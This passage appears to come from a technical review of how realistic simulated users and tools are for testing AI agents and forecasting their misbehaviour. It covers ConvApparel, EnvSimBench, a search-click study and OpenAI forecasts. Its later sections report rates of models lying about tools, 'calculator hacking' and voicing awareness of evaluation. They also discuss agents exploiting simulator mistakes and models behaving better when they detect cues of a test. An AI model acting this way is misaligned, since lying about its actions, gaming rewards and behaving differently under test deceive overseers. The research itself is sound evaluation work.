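In *ConvApparel*, Meshi, Balog and colleagues (2026) collected data at Google for a test of this kind. They had 897 paid participants shop for clothes in 4,146 conversations with an AI assistant. Without telling the participants, they sent about 80% of the shopping tasks to a good assistant and 20% to a bad one, which misread keywords, dwelt on trivia and had a degraded search function. After each task, participants reviewed the conversation and rated how they had felt at every turn. Average frustration was 0.06 with the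 good assistant and 0.16 with the bad one, and average satisfaction was 0.38 and 0.23.

The researchers then tested three simulated shoppers. The simplest was a Gemini model with a prompt describing how shoppers behave. The second also looked up the three most similar human conversations at each turn and used them as examples. The third was a Gemini model fine-tuned on human conversations.

For the main test, the second and third simulators had access only to conversations with the good assistant. When paired with the bad one, they expressed more frustration, asked more clarifying questions and accepted fewer recommendations, much as the real shoppers had. The prompted simulator mostly stayed polite and patient, according to a blog post about the work, also titled *ConvApparel* (Meshi and Goldman, 2026). The researchers also ran the test in reverse, using examples from the bad assistant and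 testing with the good one. They had too few of these examples to fine-tune a model, but the simulator that looked up examples again adapted better than the prompted one.

A discriminator could not have revealed this difference. Meshi and colleagues trained one that was 99% accurate, and it gave the simulated conversations an average probability of 0.004 of being human. The simulators that adapted to the bad assistant therefore looked almost as fake as the one that didn't. Even a classifier that used only words and pairs of words was 92% accurate.

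The discriminator was more informative when the researchers trained it on one simulator and tested it on another. After training on the prompted simulator, it recognised only 4% of the fine-tuned simulator's conversations as simulated. After training on the fine-tuned simulator, it recognised 96% of the prompted simulator's conversations. The fine-tuned simulator therefore seems to have fewer obvious flaws.

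The test with the bad assistant has its own weaknesses. A language model rated the frustration in the simulated conversations, but its ratings of the human conversations correlated only weakly with what the shoppers reported (about 0.17, where 1 is perfect agreement). People who read the transcripts did no better. The model also exaggerated the difference between the two assistants. The results cover one kind of bad assistant in one kind of shop, so they don't show how the simulators would respond to a competent but long-winded assistant, for example.

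This kind of test can measure differences between assistants as well as absolute rates. Suppose real users accept 60% of the good assistant's recommendations and 50% of the bad one's, while simulated users accept 75% and 65%. The simulator overestimates both rates by 15 points but reproduces the 10-point difference between them. That is good enough for deciding which assistant is better, but not for forecasting sales.

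The same design works for simulated tools. A developer with sessions from two coding agents could give the simulator only the first agent's recordings and then run the second agent in it. A good result suggests that the simulator will work for a new agent only if the first two differ from each other at least as much as the new one differs from them. Nobody knows that in advance, so it helps to test several pairs of agents and check whether the simulator's errors grow as the agents become less alike.

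### Measuring realism through interaction

Recordings are especially misleading when the real environment would react to the agent. A simulated stock market that replays last month's prices contains real data, but a trading agent could sell a million shares in it without moving the price.

*INTAGS* (Wei, Coletta and colleagues, 2023) measures realism while the agent under test is interacting with the market. Its simulated environment consists of background agents, which stand in for the other traders. For both the real and the simulated market, *INTAGS* estimates how a sequence of the background agents' responses affects what happens next. The difference between the two effects is the distance between the markets.

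Estimating these effects is difficult because the market's earlier state influences both the traders and later prices. If traders sell when prices are already falling, a further fall might have happened without them. Wei and colleagues treat this as a causal inference problem, then use reinforcement learning to train the background agents to reduce the distance. In their experiments, this produced more realistic market data than a generative adversarial network did.

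The equivalent test for a tool simulator is to take the same action in both environments and compare what follows. A tester could cancel an order in a real test account and in the simulation, then look up the stock level in each. This requires a real environment where the action is safe, such as a vendor's test account or a disposable copy of a database, so it can't cover actions that would be harmful in any real environment.

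*Online Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a study of video-game characters, suggests that testers miss a lot if they only read existing records. Designers of a life-simulation game listed 32 criteria for how characters should behave. Judges that read records of earlier play could assess only 54% to 56% of the criteria, because the relevant situations had rarely come up. A judge that entered the game and set up the situations itself could assess 92%. Its verdicts agreed with human labels 70% of the time, compared with 33% and 40% for the other judges.

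A tester can probe a tool simulator in the same way, using an agent that deliberately does what ordinary agents rarely do. The agent could write a file and read it back, send the same payment twice, or delete a record and search for it. Some of these probes need no real data, since a record that reappears after deletion is an error in almost any environment.

### Keeping track of several changes

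Probes like these are worth running because language models are bad at tracking what a tool call has changed. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 400 tool calls in 167 small software environments, such as a system for managing mutual funds. The researchers could run each call in the actual program, so they knew the correct result without data from deployment.

For each call, a language model received the environment's current state, the call and the tool's code, and had to write the tool's response and list every change to the state. The response counted as correct only if it matched the program's output exactly, and the list only if applying it gave exactly the right new state. The researchers tested seven leading models with reasoning switched off. The table gives the range for all seven and detailed results for one, GLM-5.

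| Changes the call should make | Calls | New state correct, all seven models | GLM-5: response correct | GLM-5: new state correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 99–100% | 77% | 100% |
| 1 or 2 | 50 | 22–50% | 94% | 44% |
| 3 to 6 | 200 | 8.5–17.5% | 81.5% | 14% |
| 7 to 12 | 50 | 4–28% | 70% | 28% |

No model got the new state right more than 4% of the time on calls that should make exactly five changes. Several did better on calls that should make seven or more, mostly because the calls they got right repeated one simple change across many records.

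The gap between GLM-5's two scores is the main concern for a discriminator test. In calls with three to six changes, GLM-5 gave the correct response 81.5% of the time but the correct new state only 14% of the time. It therefore got the response right and the state wrong in at least 67.5% of these calls.

Suppose cancelling an order should change the order's status, the stock level, the refund balance, the customer's loyalty points and the activity log. The simulator returns the same confirmation as the real tool but updates only the status. A discriminator can't detect the error from that reply. The error will show up in the transcript if the agent later checks one of the other records, such as the stock level. If the agent never does, the transcript will show no sign of the error, even though a program that checks the final state would mark the task as failed.

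Exact matching makes the models look somewhat worse than they are, because some changes include the time of execution, which a model can't know. When calls are grouped by number of changes, some groups also contain only four to six calls. Reasoning might improve the models' results. But the test was easier than real use in one important way, because the models received the full current state for every call. A simulator that has only the conversation must first work out the state, and any mistake can affect all later calls.

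Training helped only a little. A small model fine-tuned for the task got the state right in 45.3% of all calls, compared with 42.3% for the best of the seven, and it too almost always failed with five or more changes. It is safer to let an ordinary program store the state and use the language model only for what the program can't supply. OpenAI's container does this for code.

### What theory says must match

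Dann and colleagues consider how much of an environment a simulator has to get right. Matching whole trajectories under every policy would be enough for any purpose, but they regard it as infeasible in large environments. They propose a weaker standard, that every policy of interest should get nearly the same average score in the simulation as in reality:

|*V*(π, real) − *V*(π, simulated)| ≤ ε for every policy π of interest,

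where *V* is the average score and ε is the largest error the developer will accept. The score can be task success or, for a forecast, 1 if the agent misbehaves and 0 if it doesn't, which makes *V* the rate of misbehaviour.

Even if the best achievable scores match, the best strategies may differ. Suppose one strategy is best in reality and another is best in the simulation, and each succeeds 80% of the time in its own environment. An agent trained in the simulation would learn the wrong strategy for reality.

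The standard applies to every policy because training tends to push agents toward the simulator's mistakes. If a simulated tool reports success for a request that the real one would reject, an agent scores higher by making that request, and training will lead it to do so more often. Dann and colleagues suggest measuring the largest gap over a set of policies that the developer didn't use to build the simulator. If the simulated success rate is within 2 points of the real one for four older agents and 15 points off for a fifth, the reported gap would be 15 points, even though the average error is under 5.

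### Whether realism predicts usefulness

Measuring that gap requires real scores, which are expensive to collect, so developers often use a realism score instead. They assume that more realistic simulators give more accurate results. Zerhoudi tested this assumption with simulated users of search engines.

The study first measured how easily a classifier could tell each simulator's clicks from those of real users, with the leakage checks described earlier. It then tested whether the simulated users' clicks could be used to rank search systems by quality. Zerhoudi created ten artificial search systems by mixing each document's true relevance with different amounts of random noise. Each simulated user clicked through the results of all ten, and those clicks determined the systems' scores. The correct ranking came from the relevance labels supplied with the data.

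Two of the four simulators were standard click models, in which a click depends on both a result's position and its relevance. The third was a simple heuristic that used only position, clicking the first result twice as often as the second and three times as often as the third. The fourth, LLM-sim, was a hand-written click model that contained no language model but imitated habits associated with them, such as looking further down the page and rephrasing queries at length.

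Ten systems form 45 pairs, and guessing would order about half of them correctly. The table shows results for two collections of real sessions, one from AOL and one from TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations.

| Simulator | TREC: classifier's AUROC | TREC: pairs in the right order | AOL: classifier's AUROC | AOL: pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position-based click model | 0.577 | 40 | 0.910 | 41 |
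| Click model that stops when satisfied | 0.768 | 41 | 0.822 | 45 |
| LLM-sim | 0.804 | 44 | 0.896 | 44 |
| Position-only heuristic | 0.747 | 21 | 0.919 | 24 |

On the TREC data, LLM-sim was the easiest simulator to detect, but it ranked the search systems almost perfectly. The heuristic was harder to detect and ranked them no better than guessing. Its clicks followed a plausible pattern but didn't depend on whether the results were relevant, so a good search system had no advantage over a bad one. LLM-sim had odd habits, but its clicks did depend on relevance. As with the simulated shoppers, the outcome depended on whether the simulated user responded to the quality of the system.

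Zerhoudi then calculated how well several measures of realism predicted the accuracy of the rankings, using 48 runs (four simulators, two collections and six random seeds). For the classifier, the correlation was +0.09, which is not significantly different from zero. A simpler measure, which compared how far down the page real and simulated users clicked, did better. Its correlation was 0.43 in absolute value, with closer matches linked to more accurate rankings, but it explained only about 18% of the variation in ranking accuracy.

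The 48 runs come from only eight combinations of simulator and collection, so they contain less information than 48 independent runs would. If the six seeds for each combination added no information, a correlation of 0.43 would have a p-value of about 0.29. The advantage of click depth is therefore only suggestive. On AOL alone, its correlation rose to 0.75 and the classifier's to 0.51, but on TREC alone none of the distance measures was a significant predictor. The comparison between LLM-sim and the heuristic is stronger evidence. LLM-sim ranked the search systems far better in both collections, although it was easier to detect than the heuristic on TREC and almost as easy to detect on AOL. Still, all of these results come from search sessions with artificial search systems, and the simulators only chose what to click.

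Zhou and colleagues found a similar mismatch in a setting closer to today's agents. They compared six simulated users on 351 real sessions in which people and agents worked together on products such as web apps and automated workflows. The simulator that ranked the agents most accurately was not the one that behaved most like the real users. Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled the reactions of both the real and the simulated users, so its biases could make the two rankings agree more than they should.

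The researchers also planted ten defects in a simulated user and checked whether three existing sets of measures detected them. Each set detected only five or six. None detected the defect in which the simulated user was instructed to favour one agent, although this changed the agents' ranking. Another defect, ending sessions too early, made the simulated users look more realistic on the researchers' own measures of overall behaviour, because the original simulator sent more messages than real users do. The researchers' full set of measures detected all ten defects, but they had designed both the defects and the measures, and they counted a defect as detected if any one measure detected it.

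Realism still matters, since a simulator that differs wildly from real use is a poor starting point. Developers should choose realism measures related to the result they care about, and check that result directly wherever some real data exist.

### OpenAI's forecasts against later rates

The most direct check of a forecast is to release the model and measure the same rate in real use. Williams and colleagues did this for ChatGPT. They registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 in March 2026, before its release, and revised them in April after making the simulation more realistic. By then the model was in use, but the team had not looked at the outcomes. They also tested the method retrospectively on earlier releases.

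The simulation was good at predicting whether a problem would become more or less common. Over three releases, the rate of some type of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them, compared with 7 for OpenAI's existing tests, which use prompts chosen for their difficulty. The 12 included all four cases from the GPT-5.4 forecasts. When the researchers added other misbehaviour, such as lying about tools, accuracy for large changes was 84%.

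These predictions compared one simulation with another, so errors that affected both could partly cancel. For example, harassment rose from 32 to 70 cases per 100,000 responses between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. It also rose in simulation, but by much too little, from 28 to 39.

The simulation was less good at predicting the rates themselves. Forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, over 60 combinations of behaviour and release. But almost any sensible forecast would correlate well, because some kinds of misbehaviour are about a hundred times as common as others in every model. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for assuming no change from GPT-5.2's rates.

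Overall, that simple assumption was hard to beat. The simulation gave the better forecast for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was no better. It was more useful when rates changed a lot. It had the smaller error for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the other 9. Four behaviours show how much the results varied.

| Behaviour, per 100,000 responses | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
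|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Voicing awareness of an evaluation | 10.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would lie about tools three times as often as GPT-5.2. Its forecast for calculator hacking was too low by a factor of 21, while assuming no change would have been too low by a factor of 3.2. Williams and colleagues attribute this error mainly to the environment mismatch described earlier. They suspect the mismatch arose mostly because the simulation and the live product used different software to generate responses, a difference they have since corrected.

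All of these results are for chat, where the simulation produced only one new response in each conversation. The evidence for coding agents is weaker. When GPT-5.4 repeated internal Codex tasks with simulated tools, it misbehaved at rates similar to those in the real sessions. But GPT-5.4 had also produced the recordings that the simulator used, so it was likely to stay closer to the recorded path than a new model would. The researchers also forecast GPT-5.5's behaviour, but they don't compare those forecasts with what it later did.

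It is also unclear whether a higher win rate in the discriminator test leads to better forecasts. OpenAI could test this by running GPT-5.4 on the same Codex tasks twice, once with the unaided simulator (11.6% win rate) and once with the full version (49.5%). If the misbehaviour rates from the full version were much closer to the real ones, the win rate would be a useful guide for improving forecasts. If both versions were equally close, the extra realism would not have improved the forecasts.

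### The evidence each use requires

A developer should test a method for forecasting rates on several past releases before relying on it for a new one. The developer should finalize the forecasts before anyone sees the outcomes, and compare them with a forecast that the rates will stay the same. A gradual release then provides the first real sessions with the new model. If the first thousand sessions contain twice as many failed tool calls as the simulation, the developer can correct the simulator and revise the forecast before giving more people access.

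A simulation can hide a test from a model only if it has no cues that this model can notice, however realistic other judges find it. The developer can have the model label its own real and simulated sessions, with the same kinds of tasks in both, and compare how often it calls each a test. Before release, the model has no real sessions, so the developer has to use an older model's instead. The developer can also add an obvious cue to some of the simulated sessions. If the model behaves better in those, cues clearly affect its behavior, and the developer has more reason to worry about any that remain.

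To test whether a simulator ranks systems correctly, the developer needs a few systems whose order in the real environment is already known, including at least one that is clearly bad. If the bad system can't be distinguished from the others by its results in the simulator, the simulator has failed, even if its output looks natural.

It isn't known how realistic a simulator has to be for training. Meshi and Goldman call this an open question for conversational agents and propose answering it by training agents in simulation and measuring how they do with real users. Dann and colleagues report success with this kind of test, but on simple control problems without a language model. An agent's score in the simulation is poor evidence that its results will carry over, since the score may come from exploiting the simulator's mistakes.

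| Use | What has to match | Evidence to collect | What a discriminator test contributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting rates | How often the new model shows each behaviour | Forecasts for past releases checked against later real rates; direct counts of each behaviour and of triggers such as tool failures | Finds large differences, but misses rare behaviour |
| Avoiding evaluation awareness | Every cue that the model under test can notice | How often that model labels real and simulated sessions as tests; its behaviour with and without planted cues | The most direct evidence, if the judge is at least as capable as the model |
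| Ranking systems | The differences between systems | Agreement with a ranking from real use, including a clearly bad system and systems that played no part in building the simulator | Little, since an easily detected simulator may rank well and a more realistic one badly |
| Training agents | The effects of actions, including actions that become common only during training | The trained agent's score on new tasks in the real environment; checks of the state after calls that change several things | Points to possible flaws, some of them harmless |
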